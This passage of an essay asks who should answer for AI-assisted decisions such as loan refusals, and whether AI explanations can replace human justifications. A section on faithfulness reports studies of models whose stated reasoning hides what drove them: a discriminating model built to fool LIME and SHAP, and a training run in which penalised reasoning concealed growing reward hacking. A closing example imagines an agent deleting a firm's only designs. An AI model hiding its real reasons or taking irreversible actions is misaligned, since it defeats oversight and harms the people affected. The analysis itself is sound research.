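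In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI system had reported about the same scan. The figures below are the shares of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
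|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but its alarms are often false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors sided against the radiologist about 13 to 17 percentage points more often when the radiologist had overruled an AI that turned out to be right than when no AI was used. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave no clear protection, because the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling jurors about false alarms helped the radiologist a lot in the brain bleed case but not clearly in the cancer case.

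Some of the extra blame is fair, because a radiologist who dismissed a warning had a better chance to avoid the mistake. But jurors see only the alarm that proved correct. A radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to follow every alarm, including the false ones, yet a patient who has an unnecessary operation as a result can also sue. Pilots faced a similar problem in the autopilot cases, where they could be at fault for using the system badly or for leaving it off.

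### Lawyers who could have checked

Lawyers sanctioned for citing cases that an AI invented did have control over what they filed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT for research, and it produced six court decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of them. Judge Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted them for standing by the invented decisions after the other side and the court questioned them.

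LoDuca had little to do with producing the false citations, but he had enough control to keep them out of the brief. A lawyer with access to a legal database can look up six cases in a few minutes, and nobody would have punished LoDuca for removing an invented one.

Courts can also tell such people apart from those who took reasonable care, so blame in these cases roughly follows control. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and removed them from the case. One had added the citations, and the others had let the filings go out under their names without checking them. She did not sanction their firm, which had policies against this and had acted reasonably to prevent it.

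### Testing for a liability sponge

LoDuca's signature was meant to make him check the brief, and it also gave the court a person to question. Crootof and colleagues treat these as separate roles for a human in the loop, a corrective role of improving the result and an accountability role of answering for it.

A person can correct a decision only if she has some power over it, but she can answer for it as long as a forum can identify and question her. An organisation creates a sponge when it gives a person only what she needs to answer for a decision and then blames her for failing to correct it. Many laws allow this. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest criticises them for requiring a human overseer to be present without ensuring that the overseer is able to oversee anything. By contrast, a senior manager whom a British regulator fines for poor supervision is not a sponge if she had the power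 to supervise, even though she made none of the individual decisions.

The cases suggest five questions about anyone whom an organisation makes answerable for a system's decisions.

1. Could she see the facts that would have revealed the error? The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level.
2. Did she have enough time to act on them?
3. Was she competent to judge them? Two of the Air France pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice at flying by hand.
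4. Did she have the power to refuse or change the result?
5. Could she do so without a penalty? The radiologists in the experiment could overrule the AI, but at the risk of a lawsuit that they would be more likely to lose.

The first four questions cover the conditions for meaningful human involvement. The fifth is separate because a person can have full formal authority and still lose her bonus or her job for using it. If the answer to any of the five is "no", it is unfair to blame her for the error, because she could not reasonably have prevented it.

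The questions are about what the job gave Vasquez, not what she happened to know at the time. Otherwise she could excuse herself by saying she never saw Herzberg. She could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, and the NTSB thought she probably had enough time to react. It is fair to hold her answerable for not looking, although the length and monotony of the task count in her favour. She was not answerable for the design of the car's braking. Similarly, someone who certifies that she has read a file when she hasn't should answer for the false statement, whoever is to blame for the decision.

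### Four hundred decisions a day

Suppose the courier's bank now requires a loan officer to approve 400 of its model's decisions a day. In an eight-hour day, she has at most 72 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else.

The courier's file needs more than that. At twenty minutes for each application, the bank would need 17 officers to review all 400 properly. If the officer instead gives twenty minutes to just 12 doubtful files, or 3 per cent, they take four hours and leave her only 37 seconds for each of the others. She also has to know which 12 to pick. If the model selects them by its own confidence, she will miss the cases where it is confident but wrong, and the courier's application, with its quiet winters, may well be one of them.

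The loan reviewer doesn't have enough time to review each file properly, whatever her training. Whether she has enough information and authority depends on the bank. Her screen may show a score and a short summary, with the bank statements three clicks away, and she may need a manager's signature to approve a loan against the model's advice. The caseload also penalizes her for taking longer, because every twenty-minute review puts her about 16 files behind, which will show in any count of files closed.

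The officer is therefore a liability sponge for the courier's refusal. She can still fairly answer for smaller failures, such as approving a file whose first screen showed an income with an obvious extra zero, or never telling anyone that she couldn't do the job properly. Whoever decided on 400 files a day should answer for the missed winter pattern. Yet the bank formally satisfies even the strong reading of the accountability criterion, as Cigna did.

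### Moving the liability

One remedy is to place liability on the party that controlled the conditions. For the loan officer, that is mainly the bank that deployed the software, because it set her caseload. The company that built the software should share the liability if it designed a screen that hides the bank statements. Elish and Hwang want to extend accountability to the designers of software and interfaces for the same reason.

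Makers object that this would turn them into insurers of every careless user. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a company may not add a safety feature if doing so exposes it to claims that it should have added three more. It also notes that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. These concerns are a good reason to judge a design by what was feasible at the time, as Florida law does, but they don't justify exempting the maker altogether. Only the driver would then have an incentive to prevent a foreseeable lapse, and drivers can't redesign the car.

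Making the bank liable doesn't fully protect the officer, because the bank could still dismiss her after losing a case. An indemnity, a promise by the employer to cover her damages and legal costs, would help her financially. It should exclude dishonesty and recklessness, or she would have little reason to take care. But it wouldn't spare her a criminal sentence or restore a professional licence. Vasquez, for example, would still have been on probation if Uber had indemnified her.

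Limiting caseloads addresses the cause, which is that the reviewer has too little time for each file. Because files differ so much, a minimum time per file works better than a maximum number of files. The limit should come with a rule that nobody loses pay for disagreeing with the model. The drawback is the cost of 17 officers instead of one. A bank that won't pay it would do better to drop the reviewer, where the law allows this, and take responsibility for the model's decisions itself. Applicants would lose little protection, since she spends only 72 seconds on each file, and the bank could no longer use her approval as a defense.

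### Someone to sue

A defender of the current arrangement might say that blaming a person who had little control at least gives victims someone to sue. Machines can't pay damages, and their makers may be abroad or hard to identify, but a named person is easy to find. MIT Technology Review describes a Hong Kong tycoon who lost more than $20 million through an automated investment platform. There was no legal framework for suing the technology, so he sued the man who had sold it to him.

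But few safety drivers or loan officers could pay a large award, and their employers are usually liable for their mistakes anyway. Blaming the human can even reduce what the victims receive. The jury in the Benavides case valued the two victims' losses at about $129 million, but Tesla owed only 33 per cent of that, its share of the fault. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* gives the parents' part as $59 million before that reduction and about $19.5 million after it. Every ten percentage points of fault that the jurors assigned to McGee instead of Tesla reduced the compensation Tesla owed by almost $13 million, which the victims could recover only from McGee, a private motorist.

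A person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled also can't explain much about what went wrong. The loan officer could tell the courier that the score was low and that she had 72 seconds, but not why the model misread the courier's income. Suing the company doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the death of a driver whose car hit a fire engine while Autopilot was on. *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential. The settlement avoided a trial in which a jury would have examined Elon Musk's statements about the system.

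The defender's point is strongest when the maker is bankrupt or out of reach and the deployer is a small firm with no assets. Even then, compulsory insurance, like the kind most countries already require drivers to have, would pay victims more reliably than a lawsuit against an employee.

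## Whether an AI's explanation can replace a human justification

A loan officer who has 72 seconds for each file can tell the courier little more than that her score was low. Suppose the bank's software instead writes her a page listing the facts that counted against her, how much each one mattered, and what would have changed the result. If the bank kept a human only because someone has to give reasons, and the software now gives better ones, the bank no longer needs the human. If this erosion argument is right, the accountability criterion reserves fewer decisions to people as AI explanations improve.

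Accountability requires more than an explanation, because someone must also be obliged to answer for the decision and face possible consequences. But these requirements mostly don't depend on a human having made the decision, since companies already answer for and bear the consequences of decisions that none of their employees made. First-hand testimony about what drove the decision does partly depend on a human decider, as does the care a person takes because she expects questions. An AI system that accurately reported its own workings would make the human testimony unnecessary.

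The erosion argument also relies on an ambiguity in "better reasons", which could mean a more faithful explanation of what produced the refusal or a stronger justification for it. A language model that writes a persuasive case for refusing the courier may justify the refusal without showing what produced it. An accurate printout of a prejudiced model's workings would explain a refusal that nobody could justify.

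### Where an AI's reasons come from

The simplest source of an explanation is a model that people can read, such as a card that gives points for a few facts and sets a limit above which the bank refuses. Such a model is its own explanation. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommended these models for serious decisions. She reasoned that a separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy, although many people assume that readable models are less accurate.

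A bank that uses a complex model can apply a separate method afterwards to explain the model's results. Attribution methods divide the model's score among the inputs. Counterfactual methods look for a small change in the inputs that would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can give them without disclosing how its model works.

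A language model can also write its own account of a decision, either by reasoning step by step before it answers or by replying to a question afterwards. The courier would probably find this kind of account the easiest to read, and she could ask follow-up questions. But the model produces the account the way it produces any other text, which doesn't guarantee that the account describes the computation behind the decision.

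### How a correct attribution can mislead

Suppose the bank's model uses three facts about the courier. She had no income in two months of last year (A), she has no employer (B), and she owes a lot on her credit card (C). A and B together add 30 risk points, but neither adds any alone, because the model treats a gap in income as a lost job if no employer is on record. C always adds 20. The bank refuses anyone with 25 points or more.

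| Facts that apply | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None, only A, or only B | 0 | Approve |
| Only C, A and C, or B and C | 20 | Approve |
| A and B | 30 | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 50 | Refuse |

All three facts apply to the courier, so she scores 50 and the bank refuses her.

One common attribution method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. Three facts have six possible orders. A adds 30 points in the three orders where it comes after B and nothing in the other three, so its value is 15. B's value is also 15, for the same reason. C adds 20 points in every order, so its value is 20. The values add up to the total of 50 points, and C, the credit card debt, looks like the main reason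 for the refusal.

But if the courier paid off her card, she would still have 30 points and the bank would refuse her again. If she had earned something every month, she would have 20 points and get the loan. In the table, C never changes the decision, whatever the other facts are. An American bank that used these values to pick the principal reasons for its adverse action notice would list the debt first, and the courier might spend a year paying it off and still be refused.

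The arithmetic is correct, but it divides up the score, and the courier wants to know why the bank refused her. If the bank counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 and repeats the calculation, A and B get half each and C gets nothing. She can't tell from a list of reasons which calculation the bank used.

A counterfactual explanation works better here. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned something in every month. That is true, and it gives her something to dispute, since her winters are always quiet. But it would be just as true to tell her that the bank would have approved the loan if she had an employer, which is useless to someone who works for herself. The method doesn't require the bank to choose the more helpful explanation. Neither explanation shows that the model is right to treat a quiet winter as a lost job, and the bank may have no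 justification for that.

These kinds of explanation have also done little to help people who work with AI systems. According to Buijsman, users who saw attribution scores or counterfactuals performed hardly any better than users who saw only the output, and were no better at predicting what the system would do next. He concludes that these methods don't yet give people much understanding, so the results can't show what real understanding would achieve. A few studies did find an improvement when researchers designed the explanation for the task, to make the output easier to check.

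### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the example, the whole model fits in a small table, so anyone can compare an explanation with it. For a large model, researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and the early results were poor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could make two popular attribution methods produce misleading explanations. Both methods probe a model with artificial variations of a case. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race in real cases but relied on harmless factors whenever it detected an artificial one, so the explanations pointed to those factors.

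In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint had evidently changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and later ones may do better. Another Anthropic team traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the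 team asked how it had reached the correct answer, the model described carrying the one, which is a valid method taught in schools but not the method it had used.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably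 caused the decline in the first run.

An engineer who counted only the open mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. The run was small and no released model came from it, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 study by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a different penalty also led to unfaithful reasoning. That penalty is a common one that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

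These results are a particular problem for accountability, because a forum that asks for acceptable reasons creates the same kind of pressure. Suppose the bank's lawyers mark down every refusal letter that mentions the district where an applicant lives, and the bank trains its language model on their marks. The model will learn to leave districts out of its letters, but it may still refuse people because of where they live, and the letters will no longer show whether it does.

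### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of the erosion argument can reply that human testimony is no better. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen by quality. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect. In other experiments, outsiders guessing at the causes of people's behaviour gave much the same answers as the people themselves, so the people themselves were probably guessing too.

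A loan officer might likewise refuse the courier because of her accent and sincerely believe the reason was her income. If the bank accepts the officer's account, it seems inconsistent to reject a language model's account for being unfaithful.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. We ask a judge to explain a decision in terms of what she believed and was trying to achieve, not what her neurons did, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that the same kind of explanation should usually be enough from an algorithm. Alex London took a similar view of medicine in 2019. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked, so he saw no good reason to prefer an explainable system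 to a more accurate one.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022). They argued that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and applied this to automated transport. The crash in Tempe illustrates why. Engineers trying to prevent another death needed to know that the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. An explanation in terms of beliefs, such as that the car thought the road was clear, would not have helped them.

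Scale is another reason to expect a better explanation from an algorithm than from a person. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applications she handles, but a bank may use the same faulty model on every applicant. A bank that requires a better explanation for the model's decisions is arguably holding both to the same standard, since in each case the scrutiny depends on how much harm a hidden fault could do.

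A person's stated reason is also useful even if it is unfaithful. If the officer tells the courier that the bank doesn't lend to people with two months without income, her colleagues can check whether she refuses others for the same reason, and the courier can object if she approves someone with the same gap. Giving the reason commits her to applying it in future cases. Nobody is bound by a language model's stated reason unless the bank adopts it as a rule. Buijsman makes the related point that human explanations, even imperfect ones, let other people judge whether they agree with a decision.

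The best case for algorithms is that they can be examined without relying on their own explanations. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms make discrimination easier to find, provided that the law requires organisations to keep the necessary records. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote Mullainathan's point that nobody can reliably test a human judge for bias by presenting two versions of a case that differ only in the defendant's race, because the judge would remember the first version or guess the purpose of the test.

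A bank can run this test on its model. It can resubmit the courier's file, once with income in every month and once with a different address, and compare the scores. If the letter gives her income as the reason but only the new address changes the result, that explanation is false. The test can expose an unfaithful explanation even if nobody understands the model's inner workings.

The test has limits, though. The bank must have kept the version of the model that made the decision. A language model may also give different answers to the same file, so one rerun proves little. Changing one fact at a time can miss combinations. In the worked example, removing C shows that the debt didn't decide this case, but it wouldn't reveal that A and B count only together. Above all, the courier can't run the test herself. She depends on the bank or on a regulator with access to the model, so better testing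 helps official forums more than it helps her.

### What the law accepts as an explanation

The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that, unlike the assessment, showed very good credit.

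The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, so Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real result as well as the favorable one it had sent to CK. The Court tied this right to Article 22, because people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

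The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave each fact about CK, and a year's worth of other people's scores so that its account could be checked. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. By this standard, the courier's bank should tell her about the months without income. A list of Shapley values with her credit card at the top would be concise, but it would hardly help her understand or contest the refusal.

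Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This partly addresses the problem that applicants can't test an explanation themselves, because an official can compare the explanation with the real method.

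The ruling requires the agency to explain to CK how it used her data, but not to justify that use as sensible. Either a person or a program can write the explanation. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK better information, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that judgment. She lacked a true account because the agency would not give her one, and a more explainable model would not have changed that.

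Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit model. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies if a human was meaningfully involved. If a loan officer read the courier's file, considered the model's score and refused the loan, the bank would have to explain what part the score played. The officer would be the best witness, though the stockings experiment suggests the officer might be wrong. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. It will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply.

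Neither right requires a human to make the decision or write the explanation. Much of the erosion argument therefore holds for explanations under European law, provided that they are true and an organisation is responsible for giving them.

### A day in robot court

A bank could meet all these requirements and still leave the courier feeling that nobody had treated her fairly. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether better procedures could remove that feeling. In the first of two experiments, 1,710 American adults read about John Smith, who lost a case about a camera refund, bail or a prison sentence. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Participants rated the fairness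 of the procedure from 1 to 7.

The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 participants.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, participants gave about the same fairness rating to an algorithm that offered a hearing and an interpretable decision as to a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic offsetting" and conclude that procedures can match any fairness advantage human judges have.

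But this comparison favors the algorithm, because a hearing and an interpretable decision raised the ratings of human judges by about as much as those of algorithms. A human judge who offered both was still rated higher. An AI court can therefore make up the difference only if it provides something that the human court doesn't. That may often be realistic, because hearings before a machine could be cheap and many human decisions involve no hearing. The courier might find a bank whose software gives her a proper hearing as fair as one whose loan officer refuses her by form letter.

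The researchers also estimated why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. The sense that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and the sense that John could voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong, unverifiable assumptions. If the estimates are roughly right, the gap should shrink as people come to believe algorithms are accurate.

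It is less clear what the experiments show about reasons. "Interpretable" meant that John could follow a flowchart and see how much each factor mattered. The researchers said explicitly that it did not mean anyone had given him a reason for the outcome. Participants also assumed the flowchart was accurate, so they would presumably have given the same ratings to an algorithm that published a false one, as long as they didn't know it was false. Perceived fairness matters because people are more willing to obey rules they think are fair, but it is a poor test of whether a decision-maker has accounted for a decision.

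*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, makes this problem clearer. Its 7,651 participants judged decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review closed the fairness gap even if the human barely looked at the case, though only partially among black liberals, compared with completely among white and conservative participants. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like purely human ones.

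The follow-up study warns of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. These results imply that a bank that cared only about seeming fair could do so more cheaply with 72 seconds of a loan officer's time than with a faithful explanation.

### What good explanations leave undone

Suppose researchers solve the faithfulness problem and the bank's software tells the courier exactly why it refused her. It could also answer her questions at midnight, in her own language, for as long as she liked, which few loan officers would do. The erosion argument would then succeed for explanation and for much of the questioning.

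The software would only partly succeed at justification. It could produce an argument that quiet winters predict default, and the argument might be good. But a capable language model can write a decent case for refusing the courier and another for approving her. If a forum asked for both and found them equally convincing, neither would show that the bank had to decide as it did. It is also up to the bank and lawmakers to choose what counts as a good enough reason, for example whether a lender may penalise seasonal work at all. The software's arguments can inform that choice but don't settle it.

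The courier also needs someone to be responsible for the software's answers. If it tells her that three more bank statements would change the result, and the bank refuses her anyway, she can hold only the bank to that promise, just as Jake Moffatt held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told him. An explanation also doesn't correct a mistake, so somebody must have the authority to reopen the case once she has pointed out that her income always drops in winter. The bank could give that authority to a second system, but the bank would still be responsible for what that system did. Because an AI system currently has nothing that a court could take away, any consequences also fall on the bank or its managers.

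Better explanations would therefore make the middle reading of the accountability criterion easier to satisfy. The head of lending never saw the courier's application, and she couldn't defend the refusal with only a score. With a faithful explanation, she could either defend the refusal or admit that it was a mistake. Better explanations would also weaken the case for the strong reading, because the person who answers for a decision would no longer need to have made it to know the reasons for it.

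The care people take before deciding is harder to replace, because an explanation written after a refusal can't have improved the decision. Language models often do better on hard problems when they reason in writing first, so a bank might get some of the benefit of care by having the model do this before it decides. But the prospect of a complaint from the courier doesn't prompt this reasoning, and the model won't ring her about the odd winter months unless the bank has designed it to.

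Until explanations are more reliable, a bank can also avoid relying on them. Buijsman recommends keeping AI output away from the final decision in important cases. He describes a health insurer whose system pays the claims it rates highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice. Employees still approve many of these claims, and when they reject one, they can give their own reasons. The courier's bank could let its model approve the easy loans and have officers decide the others from the documents.

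This arrangement assumes that only refusals need reasons, which is true for applicants, but a regulator may also ask why the bank approved so many loans that went bad. The officers would also know that the model had not approved any of the files they saw, which might make them suspicious of the courier before they read the file. And the bank would need enough officers to read each file properly, which takes about twenty minutes.

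## How the criterion compares with stakes, reversibility and checkability

A bank whose officers need twenty minutes per file has to choose which files they read. Under the accountability criterion, they would handle every decision that an outsider may ask the bank to justify. The bank would choose differently if it went by stakes, reversibility or checkability.

- **Stakes:** keep a decision with a human if a mistake would do serious harm.
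- **Reversibility:** keep it with a human if nobody could undo a mistake at a reasonable cost.
- **Checkability:** keep it with a human if an outsider can't check the result without trusting whoever produced it.

Stakes, reversibility and checkability often rank the same decisions differently. Shredding a bus ticket is irreversible but harmless, while a wrong tax bill for $50,000 is serious but easy to cancel. Checkability is separate from both. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a 300-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone can confirm a proposed answer by multiplying. Nobody can similarly confirm that the bank was right to refuse the courier, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

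### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts automated decisions mainly by stakes and reversibility. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit or benefit. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels.

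| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decisions | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | No |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | No |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Yes |

A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

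The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 60 mitigation points (80 per cent) can take 15 per cent off its risk score. Suppose the courier applies for a federal grant towards an electric van, and the system that assesses applications has 90 risk points. That is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, so an official must make the final decision. If the department also has 60 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent. That puts the system at Level II, where it may refuse her application without an official.

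Some of the mitigation questions cover audit trails, the reasons the system produces, and the process for challenging a decision. A department can therefore avoid the duty to have a human decide partly by preparing to answer properly to the courier. On the strong reading of the accountability criterion, however, having to answer to her creates that duty.

The score is also a rough measure of stakes. The questions about the decision and its impact, including how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, are worth only 60 of the 169 points. A system that scored all 60 and nothing else would have 36 per cent and stay at Level II. A system with such serious effects would probably score points elsewhere too, but irreversibility alone doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know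 an answer, so a department that knows little about its system may end up at a lower level.

The directive has changed since 2019. Etemad (2026) reports in *SCITUS* that it was amended after a fourth review, and that systems from before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The consultation draft for that review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also proposed that people be able to override the system at Levels I and II. Etemad still lists human review as a requirement at Levels III and IV, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same rule from the 2023 text.

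At every level, departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision. Canada thus allows software to make decisions that people are entitled to challenge, if the effects are modest.

### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can show whether ordinary people would reserve the same decisions to humans. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, chose 100 tasks, from reading bedtime stories to judging whether a defendant will reoffend. Each participant, recruited online in the United States, rated one task on their motivation to do it, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in AI to do it. They then chose how much AI should be involved, from 1 (none) to 4 (full automation). In one version, participants imagined doing the task themselves. In the other, they imagined asking someone else to do it, such as an expert, so the researchers left out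 motivation. The researchers kept 992 responses, or about five per task in each version.

The survey treated accountability as one part of risk. Participants rated how far they agreed that if the task went wrong, "someone needs to be held accountable". In the version about asking someone else, this rating had a correlation of −0.12 with willingness to delegate, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The other version showed no significant correlation either. Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.52, followed by trust that the machine would act in line with the participant's interests and values, at 0.52 and 0.48. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 1.5 per cent for a correlation of −0.12.

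This result isn't evidence for stakes over accountability, because the expected harm of a failure was no better a predictor, at −0.11. It also doesn't test the accountability criterion directly, because "someone" could be a company, as on the weak reading, and the statement doesn't mention outsiders. The accountability ratings may also have varied too little to predict much. Participants rated accountability at 4.0 out of 5 for diagnosing flu and 4.2 for explaining a cancer diagnosis to a patient, but they wanted far less AI involvement in the cancer conversation (1.4 against 2.4). The survey had no questions about whether a mistake could be undone or whether an outsider could check the result.

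None of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favoured full automation. If these preferences depend on trust in the machine's ability, they should change as AI improves. A newer survey is consistent with that. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations and found that they welcomed automation for about 46 per cent of them. But workers may be glad to hand over a tedious task whose result matters a great deal to somebody else, and a survey of workers doesn't measure what that other person wants.

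### Five decisions under four criteria

Two cases illustrate the differences. Suppose the courier asks her bank for $300 to replace a broken phone, and the bank refuses. Later, her delivery app closes her account for suspected fraud.

In Utah, a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

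The fourth decision is whether to accept a mathematical proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

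An AI agent at a family-owned engineering firm might delete the only copy of twenty years of designs to free up storage. If the files contain no personal data and no law requires the firm to keep them, no outsider is entitled to ask about the deletion.

The table shows who should make each decision under each criterion, using the strong reading of the accountability criterion.

| Decision | Accountability | Stakes | Reversibility | Checkability |
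|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a $300 loan | Human: she may ask why | AI: the harm is small | AI: the bank can still lend | Human: nobody learns whether she would have repaid |
| Close a worker's account | Human: she may ask why | Human: she loses her income | Unclear: the app can reopen the account, but the lost work is gone | Human: the app holds the evidence |
| Prescribe an acne treatment | Human: the patient and the state may ask | AI: the listed treatments are fairly mild | AI: the patient can usually stop | Unclear: another doctor can judge the choice, but only from a reliable record |
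| Accept a machine-checked proof | Human: journals and other mathematicians may ask | AI: an error would waste time but rarely hurt anyone | AI: the author can withdraw it | AI: anyone can run the check |
| Delete the only copy of the designs | AI: no outsider may ask | Human: the firm loses years of work | Human: there is no other copy | Human: nobody can now tell what the files were worth |

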